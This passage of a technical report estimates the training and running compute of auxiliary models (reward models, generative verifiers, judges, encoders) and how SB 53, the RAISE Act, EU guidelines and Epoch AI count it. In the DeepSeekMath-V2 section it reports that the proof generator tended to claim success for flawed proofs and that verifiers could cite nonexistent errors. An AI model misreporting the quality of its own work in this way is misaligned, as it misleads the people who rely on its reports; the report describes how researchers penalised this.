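Either state could clarify its counting rule. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can apply the definition simply and before training begins, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a narrow count, because outsiders can sometimes estimate the compute of a main run from published parameter and token counts but rarely know anything about the auxiliary runs. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can issue rules.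 National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises developers to write a memorandum that records their "computing assumptions". A developer close to 10^26 operations would need to explain in that memorandum how it counted its graders' compute.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's figures have no legal force, but people use them to judge which models the legal thresholds cover. Pistillo and Villalobos relied on them when they wrote at the end of 2024 that around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP.

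Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, defines training compute as the total for a model, "pretrain + finetune". Separate columns hold the fine-tuning compute and the name of any base model. In its guidance on estimation, Epoch AI adds that the total includes "pretrained base models used as components", which would seem to cover a pretrained encoder inside a larger model. On a plain reading, the total excludes the compute used to train a reward model, because a reward model is not a component of the finished model and training it is neither pretraining nor fine-tuning of that model. Epoch AI does not directly address whether reward models count.

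Epoch AI decides what counts as fine-tuning by following the developer's description or looking for a distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model. The fine-tuning column therefore depends partly on what developers call their stages. The training time field follows a different rule. It includes reinforcement learning but leaves out time spent on an earlier base model, so the hours and the FLOP in one entry can refer to different amounts of work.

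The guidance has no worked example of a model with a separately trained encoder or reward model. It reproduces the note for Meta's Llama 2-70B (2023), which contains two estimates of training compute. One multiplies 1,720,320 chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and 40% utilisation to get 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The other multiplies 6 by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens to get 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Both estimates cover only pretraining. Meta also fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and trained reward models for them, but the note contains no figure for either.

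Such an omission hardly matters for a single entry, because even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. Omissions can matter more for trends, because an error that grows over time changes the slope. If, for illustration, the omitted share of compute rose from 1% to 30% over some period, the database would understate growth over that period by a factor of about 1.4.

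### One project under four rules

A hypothetical project illustrates the differences. A developer pretrains a language model, adds an encoder and trains the two together, then applies reinforcement learning with a generative verifier. The developer also trains a teacher model that supplies some of the data and discards several unsuccessful versions.

| Item | FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Epoch AI |
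|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the encoder | 10^24 | Counts | Counts | Probably counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts and updates | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Tuning the verifier | 2 × 10^22 | Left out | Counts | Silent | Probably left out |
| Running the verifier | 8 × 10^24 | Unclear | Counts | Silent, arguably counts | Unclear |
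| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Left out | Counts | Silent, probably left out | Probably left out |
| Discarded versions | 10^25 | Left out | Counts | Silent | Probably left out |
| Total without unclear or silent items | | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.51 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^25 | 9.3 × 10^25 |

The teacher accounts for most of the gap between the totals, and tuning the verifier does not visibly change any of them. Under the two state laws, the model becomes a frontier model only if the compute for running the verifier is counted, which raises the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The developer might not know this when training begins, because the verifier's share depends on how many rollouts the reinforcement learning turns out to need.

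## Reward models: from InstructGPT to POLAR

Training a reward model can take anywhere from a few chip-hours to more than 150,000. It takes the least compute when a developer adapts an existing language model with a modest set of human judgements, and the most when the reward model has its own pretraining run.

### How a language model becomes a scorer

The classic type of reward model, a scalar reward model, is a language model with a new final layer. The original layer turns an internal vector into a probability for every possible next token. The new layer is much smaller and turns the vector at the end of the answer into one score. The rest of the network keeps what it learned in pretraining.

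The model then trains on pairs of answers in which people, or other models, have marked the better one. The loss for each pair is:

- loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the other answer and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a judge would prefer y_w. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, this probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it.

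### InstructGPT's bill

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, in unusual detail. The system is old, but its basic training method is still in use. The largest main model had 175 billion parameters, and the reward model had 6 billion. OpenAI also tried a 175-billion-parameter reward model, but its training could be unstable, and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

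Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus ties. OpenAI put all the answers to a prompt in one batch and ran each answer through the reward model once, so 36 comparisons took only nine forward passes. OpenAI trained the model for a single epoch, because further epochs quickly made it worse on new comparisons. The amount of labelled data therefore limited how much compute OpenAI could usefully use to train the reward model.

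Ouyang and colleagues report compute in petaflop/s-days. One of these is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. They give no figure for the reward model, but the training formula gives an estimate. Prompts averaged 199 tokens. With 6.5 answers per prompt, the midpoint of the range, and 200 tokens per answer (both assumptions), the sum is:

- tokens: 33,207 × 6.5 × 399 ≈ 8.6 × 10^7
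- compute: 6 × 6 × 10^9 × 8.6 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^18 FLOP

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on written examples | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.13% |
| Training the reward model (estimate) | 0.04 | 3 × 10^18 | 0.001% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 1.6% |

The estimate could be too low, because the same method gives 1.1 petaflop/s-days for the fine-tuning stage, while the reported figure is 4.9. The reported figure fits much better if OpenAI padded every example to the model's limit of about 2,000 tokens and counted the padding too. In that case, the reward model would have taken 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, which is still only 0.005% of pretraining.

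The reported compute for GPT-3 implies about 300 billion training tokens. If the 6-billion-parameter version, the reward model's base model, was trained on as many, its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3,500 times the first estimate for the reward model.

The 60 petaflop/s-days for reinforcement learning include training on ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed in to stop the model from losing older skills. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 rollouts. If each example filled the 2,000-token window, this text accounts for about 51 petaflop/s-days, leaving about nine for generating rollouts, scoring them and learning from the scores.

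### The value function

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that uses a value function. The reward model scores a finished answer, but the same score may be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one. The value function provides a baseline by predicting the final reward at each token, and PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome after it was better than predicted. This makes the learning signal less noisy and gives some indication of which part of an answer earned the reward.

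The reward model can stay frozen, but the developer has to update the value function along with the main model at every step, because each update to the main model changes the rewards that the value function predicts.

In InstructGPT, the value function had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. Updating it took about a thirtieth as much compute per token as updating the 175-billion-parameter main model. Again assuming 200-token answers, updating the value function over 256,000 rollouts took 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP, slightly more than the first estimate for training the reward model. OpenAI used the same value function for a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The value function was more than four times the size of that model, so updating it took correspondingly more compute than updating the model on the same rollouts.

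Suppose instead, for illustration, that the main model, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value function all have N parameters. For each token in a rollout, the developer needs:

- 2N FLOP for each of the four models to generate, check, score or predict, 8N in total;
- 6N to update the main model;
- 6N to update the value function.

The value function accounts for 8N of the total of 20N, or 40%.

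Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, avoids this cost. The main model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score takes the place of the prediction. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, give the formula for the advantage of answer i, the amount by which it beat expectations:

- advantage = (r_i − μ) / s

Here μ is the average score in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1.

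GRPO also has drawbacks. It gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token is part of a decisive step or filler. If all the answers in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from their scores, though generating the answers took as much compute as usual. A developer may therefore need more rollouts, which would use up part of the saving. EU guidelines exempt the training of a value function from the total reported to the Commission, so dropping one reduces that total by far less than it reduces the compute a developer uses.

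### WorldPM: preference data from a public forum

InstructGPT's reward model took little compute to train because human comparisons are scarce. For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University used a larger source of preferences, forum votes. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one pass through this data, about 30 billion tokens.

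Wang and colleagues do not report chip-hours. By the formula, training the largest model took 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 3 × 10^10 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is thousands of times the estimate for InstructGPT's reward model but only 0.03% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. They call their dataset modest compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary pretraining.

When the task was to spot answers with planted errors or answers that missed the question, WorldPM's loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On tests with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics or coding, more data improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model on none of the tests, the 7-billion one on some and the 72-billion one on all. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help any of the models. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since many judges favour longer answers and WorldPM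 relied less on length the longer it trained. Correcting for length and formatting put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but extra data still brought no gain.

This pattern weakens the case for using much more compute to train reward models. Developers can already check much mathematics and code without a reward model, using fixed rules such as comparing a final result or running a program. They need reward models most for matters of taste, where forum data stopped helping early. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect progress there to come more from better annotation than from additional pretraining data.

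WorldPM is more useful as a starting point. The team tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on smaller sets of human preferences, with and without the forum stage. With about 7,000 comparisons, the forum stage raised accuracy at judging code from 60.8% to 69.3%. With 800,000 comparisons, it raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. The forum data seems to have provided much of the benefit of a larger human dataset.

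The team then used both kinds of reward model to train the reasoning model QwQ-32B with GRPO. With the forum stage, the score on Qwen's internal coding test, which outsiders cannot repeat, rose from 56.6 to 64.5. The score on general questions rose by only about one point, and the score on the public benchmark Alpaca Eval barely changed.

### POLAR: pretraining without preferences

POLAR, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, does without preferences for most of its training. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from a known result about reinforcement learning. Suppose that training maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best possible outcome is then a model π* that satisfies:

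- r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The reward for an answer therefore measures how much more likely the ideal model is to write it than the starting model is. Dou and colleagues infer that a network can learn much of what a reward model needs by learning to tell models apart. They call such a network a "policy discriminator", where a policy is the model that writes the answers. The training requires no human judgement, because the developer already knows which model wrote each answer.

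The training data comes from a pool of 184 models, including 78 saved checkpoints of a single one:

1. The developer takes the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. One model from the pool writes two continuations and another model writes one.
3. The reward model sees one of the first model's continuations as a reference.
4. It learns to score the first model's other continuation above the second model's, with the same kind of pairwise loss as before.

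The larger POLAR model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text. Only after that was it trained on human judgments, using 150,000 examples in which people ranked three answers. During reinforcement learning, POLAR compares each rollout with a reference answer. In these experiments, stronger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reference answers.

| Stage | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
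|---|---|---|
| Reward pretraining: tokens | 0.94 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| Reward pretraining: chips and time | 320 H800s, 57 hours | 912 H800s, 175 hours |
| Reward pretraining: chip-hours | 18,240 | 159,600 |
| Reward pretraining: FLOP by formula | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Tuning on human rankings: chip-hours | 4 | 8 |

Pretraining POLAR-7B took about 20,000 times as many chip-hours as tuning it on human rankings. It also took 35 times as many as the largest reinforcement learning run in the paper, which used 4,608 chip-hours to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Almost all of the combined compute for that run and the reward model therefore went to the reward model. This comparison is a little unfair because the same reward model was used in several runs and could be used in many more.

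An estimate from chip-hours is higher. The H800, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit format. Assuming 40% utilisation, 159,600 chip-hours come to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The estimates may differ partly because the reference text goes through the model twice, once with each candidate.

Neither estimate includes the compute used to generate the 3.6 trillion tokens. Dou and colleagues warn that sampling so much text takes a lot of compute, but they don't say how much. The base models that generated 99% of the text average about 12 billion parameters. If each generated an equal share, sampling took 2 × 12 × 10^9 × 3.6 × 10^12 ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP, more than half as much as the training.

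POLAR-7B also started from an existing language model, InternLM2.5, which had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. POLAR-7B's additional pretraining used almost as many tokens.

Pretraining POLAR-7B took only 0.4% to 0.6% as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the estimate. That is 0.15% to 0.23% of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that built POLAR-7B for a model near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could leave compute equal to about 2% of that threshold out of its total.

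### What the extra compute bought

Dou and colleagues separate the effects by training InternLM3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, against different reward models. The table gives its average score on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Conventional | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With reference answers | 59.45 | 60.76 |
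| With reference answers and reward pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

Reward pretraining added 2.4 points with the larger reward model and 3.2 with the smaller one. The smaller model with pretraining beat the larger one without it, so pretraining helped more than the extra parameters did in this experiment. But with the larger reward model, most of the 6.7-point total gain came from ordinary reinforcement learning and the reference answers, which used almost none of the 159,600 chip-hours.

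References also explain part of POLAR's success at predicting human preferences. In creative writing, POLAR-1.8B picked the better of two answers 85.5% of the time, compared with about 60% for the best conventional reward model tested. An OpenAI embedding model, which only measures how similar two texts are, reached 78.1% by choosing the answer closer to the reference. It did much worse than POLAR in some other categories, such as coding, and 8.5 points worse on average.

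POLAR's loss is proportional to C^(−0.0342), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 8%. The POLAR paper fitted this curve to five models of at most 1 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about reward models of frontier size. The practical benefit of more compute also varies. Going from POLAR-1.8B to POLAR-7B took about 15 times the compute and raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B by 3.6 points, but that of InternLM3-8B by only 0.6.

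### What decides the size of the bill

A reward model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. WorldPM's largest model is ten times the size of POLAR-7B, but its preference training took less than a tenth of the compute because it used 30 billion tokens, compared with 3.6 trillion for POLAR-7B. The number of tokens depends on who or what supplies the comparisons.

When people supply the comparisons, training a reward model takes little compute. As a generous hypothetical, training a 70-billion-parameter reward model on a million comparisons between pairs of 1,000-token answers would take 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.002% of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Retraining it a hundred times as the main model changes would still take only 0.2%.

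Training on text that needs no labeling removes this limit. The same 70-billion-parameter reward model would need about 9 trillion tokens to reach 10% of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, two and a half times as many as POLAR-7B was trained on. Generating them with models like those in POLAR's pool would take another 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Such a run is technically possible, but the published gains do not yet give a developer much reason to pay for one.

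## Generative verifiers: DeepSeekMath-V2

A generative verifier, unlike a scalar reward model, may write thousands of tokens before it scores an answer, so running it can take as much compute as the main model's reinforcement learning. Developers accept this because some of the tasks they want to train on can't be checked with less compute.

### Where rule-based checks stop

Much reasoning training needs no verifier model, because fixed rules can check numerical answers and code. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a paper on two Nvidia models, the training system compiles each C++ solution to a programming problem, runs it against tests and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. These checks take far less compute than generating the answer.

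*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out that rule-based checks of written answers need a well-structured reference answer, which limits them to a few subjects. *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the examples of medical consultations and long-form writing, which usually have no single correct output to compare with.

Mathematical proofs are also hard to check automatically, because every step has to be right and there is often no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) add in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a correct final answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, since a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors. They found that models trained on final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious gaps. Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof mechanically only if it is written in a formal language, so a person or a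 model has to read proofs written in ordinary language.

### Verdicts as text

The generative verifier took its current form in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). The team showed a language model a problem and a solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a longer version, the model wrote a step-by-step check before answering yes or no. Individual checks contain mistakes, so the team sampled 32 per solution and averaged the probabilities of "Yes".

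One of their examples is a school math problem about streaming services. Two services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and the solution put the price of the pair at $8 instead of $16. A scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The verifier that wrote out its checks recalculated the price, found the error, and gave an average score of 0.0015.

A verifier with 9 billion parameters raised the share of grade-school math problems solved by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4% by choosing among several of the model's solutions. The verifier only selected finished answers and was not used to train the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues also trained their verifiers to write correct solutions, because they expected practice at either task to help with the other. DeepSeek later combined solving and checking on a larger scale.

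### How DeepSeek trained the verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025, is a language model that writes proofs in ordinary language and checks them. DeepSeek began with the verifier:

1. The team collected 17,503 competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, favouring recent ones that ask for a proof.
2. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds.
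3. Mathematicians scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0.
4. A language model, already fine-tuned on mathematics and code, learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof that lists any problems and ends with a score.

The reward for an analysis was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's. For example, if the expert gave a flawless proof 1 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5. An analysis in the wrong format received a reward of 0.

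Under this reward, a verifier can give a bad proof the right score even if its analysis cites errors that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those grades. The meta-verifier is given the problem, the proof and the analysis, and assesses whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on nonexistent errors received little reward.

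After this change, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores were as accurate as before. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the grades came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the training reward. DeepSeek also trained the verifier on the experts' grades of analyses, so that one model could both score proofs and grade analyses.

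### How the verifier rewards the generator

The proof generator learns from the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to claim success even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded both parts:

- reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high if the generator's score for its own proof is close to the verifier's and the verifier rates the written assessment as sound. The table gives the rewards for an assessment that is otherwise perfect.

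| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting a failure therefore receives a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing the proof receives a higher reward still. The scheme also increases the compute needed to run the verifier, which has to assess both the proof and the self-assessment.

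### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and people took longer to find them. DeepSeek automated the labelling in the following way:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the model writes m meta-checks, and the analysis stands if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score given, the proof gets that score.
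4. If no analysis turns up a confirmed problem, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

The method relies on the observations that running more analyses makes it more likely that one will catch a real error, and that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. It replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels it produced agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

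### One model or two

In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined verification and generation skills. DeepSeek made that checkpoint by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs and training on the good ones.

The verifier and generator therefore had separate weights during a round, but each generator was initialized from a verifier. The final generator can both write and verify proofs, and it produced the competition results without a separate verifier.

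DeepSeekMath-V2 performed strongly for 2025, solving five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scoring 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but DeepSeek's verifier graded that comparison, and the generator had been trained to satisfy a verifier of that kind.

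The competition scores also depended on a great deal of computation after training, which the training total excludes. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, one at a time, and wrote a revised proof from each of the 512 pairs. It could repeat this for up to 16 rounds.

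DeepSeek did not publish the FLOP or chip-hours for any part of the training. It also did not report the number of expert labels, the number of rounds and rollouts, the values of n, m and k, or the typical length of a check. Any estimate of the verifier's compute would therefore be guesswork, but a calculation with assumed numbers can show what that compute depends on.

### The compute for checking one rollout

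Suppose the main model and the verifier each have 37 billion active parameters. This is the number *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists for DeepSeek-V3.2, a close relative of the model DeepSeekMath-V2 started from. Suppose also that a rollout has 20,000 tokens and that the verifier writes eight checks of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek used eight checks per proof when it graded its own 91 problems, but the number it used in training is unknown.

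| Item | Sum | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the rollout | 2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 20,000 | 1.5 × 10^15 |
| Training on the rollout | 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 20,000 | 4.4 × 10^15 |
| Rollout in total | 8 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 20,000 | 5.9 × 10^15 |
| Writing eight checks | 2 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 80,000 | 5.9 × 10^15 |

Running the verifier takes as much compute as the main model's reinforcement learning. If the two models are the same size, the two amounts are equal when the checks contain four times as many tokens as the rollout, because each rollout token takes 8 FLOP per parameter and each verifier token takes 2. A single 10,000-token check would add 12.5% to the compute for a 20,000-token rollout.

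The table excludes the compute the verifier uses to read its input. If the verifier has to read all 20,000 tokens, this adds 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP when the eight checks share one pass over the text. It adds eight times as much when each check processes the text separately, which brings the verifier's compute to three times that of the rollout. Developers can reduce this compute by leaving the main model's reasoning out of the judge's input, as in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), where the judge receives only the final answer.

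The assumed length of the checks is plausible for a reasoning verifier. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that capped each output from the verifier and the main model at 12,000 tokens, although the averages may be much lower.

Labelling a proof automatically could take more compute than generating it. If the verifier writes 16 analyses of 10,000 tokens each, reports a problem in half of them, and each of those needs eight meta-checks of 5,000 tokens (all assumed numbers), one label takes 480,000 tokens. At 37 billion active parameters, that is 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about six times the compute for generating the proof and training on it.

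Longer checks don't always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter main models that learned from different judges of the same size, using Elo ratings, where a higher number means more wins in direct comparisons. The main model peaked at 803 and later fell to 501 with a trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, and peaked at 961 with a trained judge that gave only its verdict. In a separate test in the same paper, the most accurate judge did not necessarily train the best model. These are small models in one setting, but the results give developers a reason to test short checks before spending compute on long ones.

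### Separate judges

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family uses separate judges. For Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 3 billion active parameters, Nvidia used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B-A22B to compare two answers. Qwen3-235B-A22B is an open-weight model with 22 billion active parameters. The judge reasons about both answers, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks them. Nvidia trained it on human preferences and synthetic safety data.

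The judge has about seven times as many active parameters as the model it grades. If a comparison were as long as a rollout, generating it would take about 1.8 times as much compute as generating the rollout and training on it.

The number of comparisons therefore matters. Nano wrote 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Nvidia arranged the answers in a circle and compared each only with the next, so it needed 16 comparisons and judged every answer twice, once in each position. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later Nvidia project that used the same base model for its judge but went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. With 16 answers per prompt, that takes 7.5 times as many comparisons.

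*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used a judge with the same starting point, but trained to follow written principles on matters such as safety. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the largest model in the family, Nvidia instead tuned a copy of Ultra as the judge, according to a model card reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. The copy must come from an earlier checkpoint, because Nvidia used it to train the finished Ultra. Nvidia's page for Ultra lists the judge as a separate download.

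For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia trained a new version of Ultra's judge with a penalty for long reasoning. Nvidia reports that this change and a faster way of generating text together made training substantially faster. It used the judge to train an alignment teacher, one of several specialised copies from which the main model then learned.

A judge can also be much smaller than the main model. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes how the shopping platform Shopee used a judge with 8 billion parameters for a reasoning model of hundred-billion scale. Shopee trained and froze the judge before the main model's reinforcement learning began.

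### Models that judge themselves

In 2024, DeepSeek was already using V3 to give feedback on V3's own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgement, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. On a test of how well models pick the better of two answers, six votes raised V3's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, does the same in its general reinforcement learning. When no rule can check its answers, K2 acts as its own critic and scores them against a rubric, or list of criteria, according to Kimi, the company's product site. Moonshot keeps training the critic on rollouts from tasks that rules can check, in the hope that better judgement on those tasks carries over to subjective ones. This critic writes judgements and is not a value function. It is unclear whether the critic and the model in training always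 share the same weights. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to look for factual claims that the provided text doesn't support.

DeepSeek-V4 combines the roles more completely. For hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models. Instead, the model being trained grades its own rollouts, and DeepSeek trains both its grading and its answers with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that this improves performance with few human annotations, because the model can use its own reasoning when it grades.

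However, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models separately, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then replaced the usual final round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the model it would release wrote answers and learned to match the specialists' token probabilities. The judge thus seems to have shared its weights with the specialist being trained.

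Scoring by distillation takes a quarter of the compute of the eight written checks in the example, because the teacher only has to read the 20,000-token rollout once. For a teacher with 37 billion active parameters, this takes 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP. Training the teachers takes additional compute. Nvidia also trained more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

| Main model | Judge where rules fail | Trained separately |
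|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A verifier from which the generator descends | The first meta-verifier |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | A tuned copy of Qwen3-235B-A22B | The judge |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | A tuned copy of Ultra | The judge and more than ten teachers |
| Kimi K2 | K2 itself | A judge of factual support |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The network in training | More than ten specialists |

### What "auxiliary" means when weights are shared

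Nemotron 3 Nano's judge is an auxiliary model under any definition, since none of its parameters are in the released model. Ultra's judge is also a separate model, but it started as a copy of Ultra, so only the compute used to tune it counts as auxiliary training compute.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is harder to classify because its verifier served as a reward model while the generator trained, but the generator had started from the verifier's weights. Training the verifier was therefore also an early stage of training the main model, and any rule that counts updates to the released model's parameters would include that compute in the main total. The same rule would exclude the first meta-verifier, which contributed only grades. Earlier verifiers are harder to count because DeepSeek used rejection fine-tuning between rounds, and Shao and colleagues don't specify which checkpoint it started from. If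 it was an older checkpoint, the earlier verifiers' skills reached the final model through training examples rather than inherited weights.

If the same weights are trained both to answer and to judge those answers, there is no separate auxiliary training to exclude, even though the EU's exemption mentions auxiliary models that coincide with the main model.

Running the verifier still takes compute, and the amount can grow when the weights are shared. A frozen verifier only generates its checks, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer also trains the model on those checks to improve its judgement, each token takes 8 FLOP per parameter. The eight checks in the example would then take 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, four times as much as the rollout they grade. The developer does not have to train on every check, but each one it does train on is itself a rollout.

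The same work can therefore count differently depending on whether the judge is a separate model. Suppose a judge with 37 billion active parameters learns from a million of its own checks, each 10,000 tokens long. Generating the checks and training on them takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The EU exempts this compute as auxiliary training if the judge is separate, but counts it in full as part of the main model's training if the model judges itself. This is only 0.03% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so it would rarely determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The compute used to run the judge could matter more, because it grows with every rollout. A developer can separate that compute from the rest only by recording which tokens were answers and which were checks.

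## Vision and audio encoders: Llama 3 and Qwen3-Omni

An encoder ships as part of the main model, unlike a reward model or a verifier. Pretraining one takes little compute by frontier standards. Pretraining Llama 3's image encoder took about 0.03% of the compute Meta used to pretrain the 405-billion-parameter language model. Connecting the encoder to the language model took about 200 times as much compute as pretraining the encoder.

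### How developers train an encoder

Many vision encoders come from contrastive training on images and captions. The developer trains two networks, called towers, side by side. The image tower turns each picture into a vector, and the text tower turns each caption into a vector of the same length. At each step, the developer compares every picture in a batch with every caption and updates both towers, so that matching vectors become more alike and mismatched ones less alike. In SigLIP, Google's version of the method, the loss for picture i and caption j is:

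- loss = −log σ(z × (t × x_i·y_j + b))

Here x_i·y_j is the dot product of the two vectors, which measures their similarity, and t and b are learned numbers that adjust its scale. The label z is 1 if the caption belongs to the picture and −1 if it doesn't, and σ is the function used in training reward models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes batches of 32,000 pairs, or about a billion comparisons per step.

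Comparing vectors takes much less compute than producing them. The image tower cuts each picture into small square patches and processes each patch much as a language model processes a token. The usual formula for training compute therefore also works for encoders, with patches in place of tokens.

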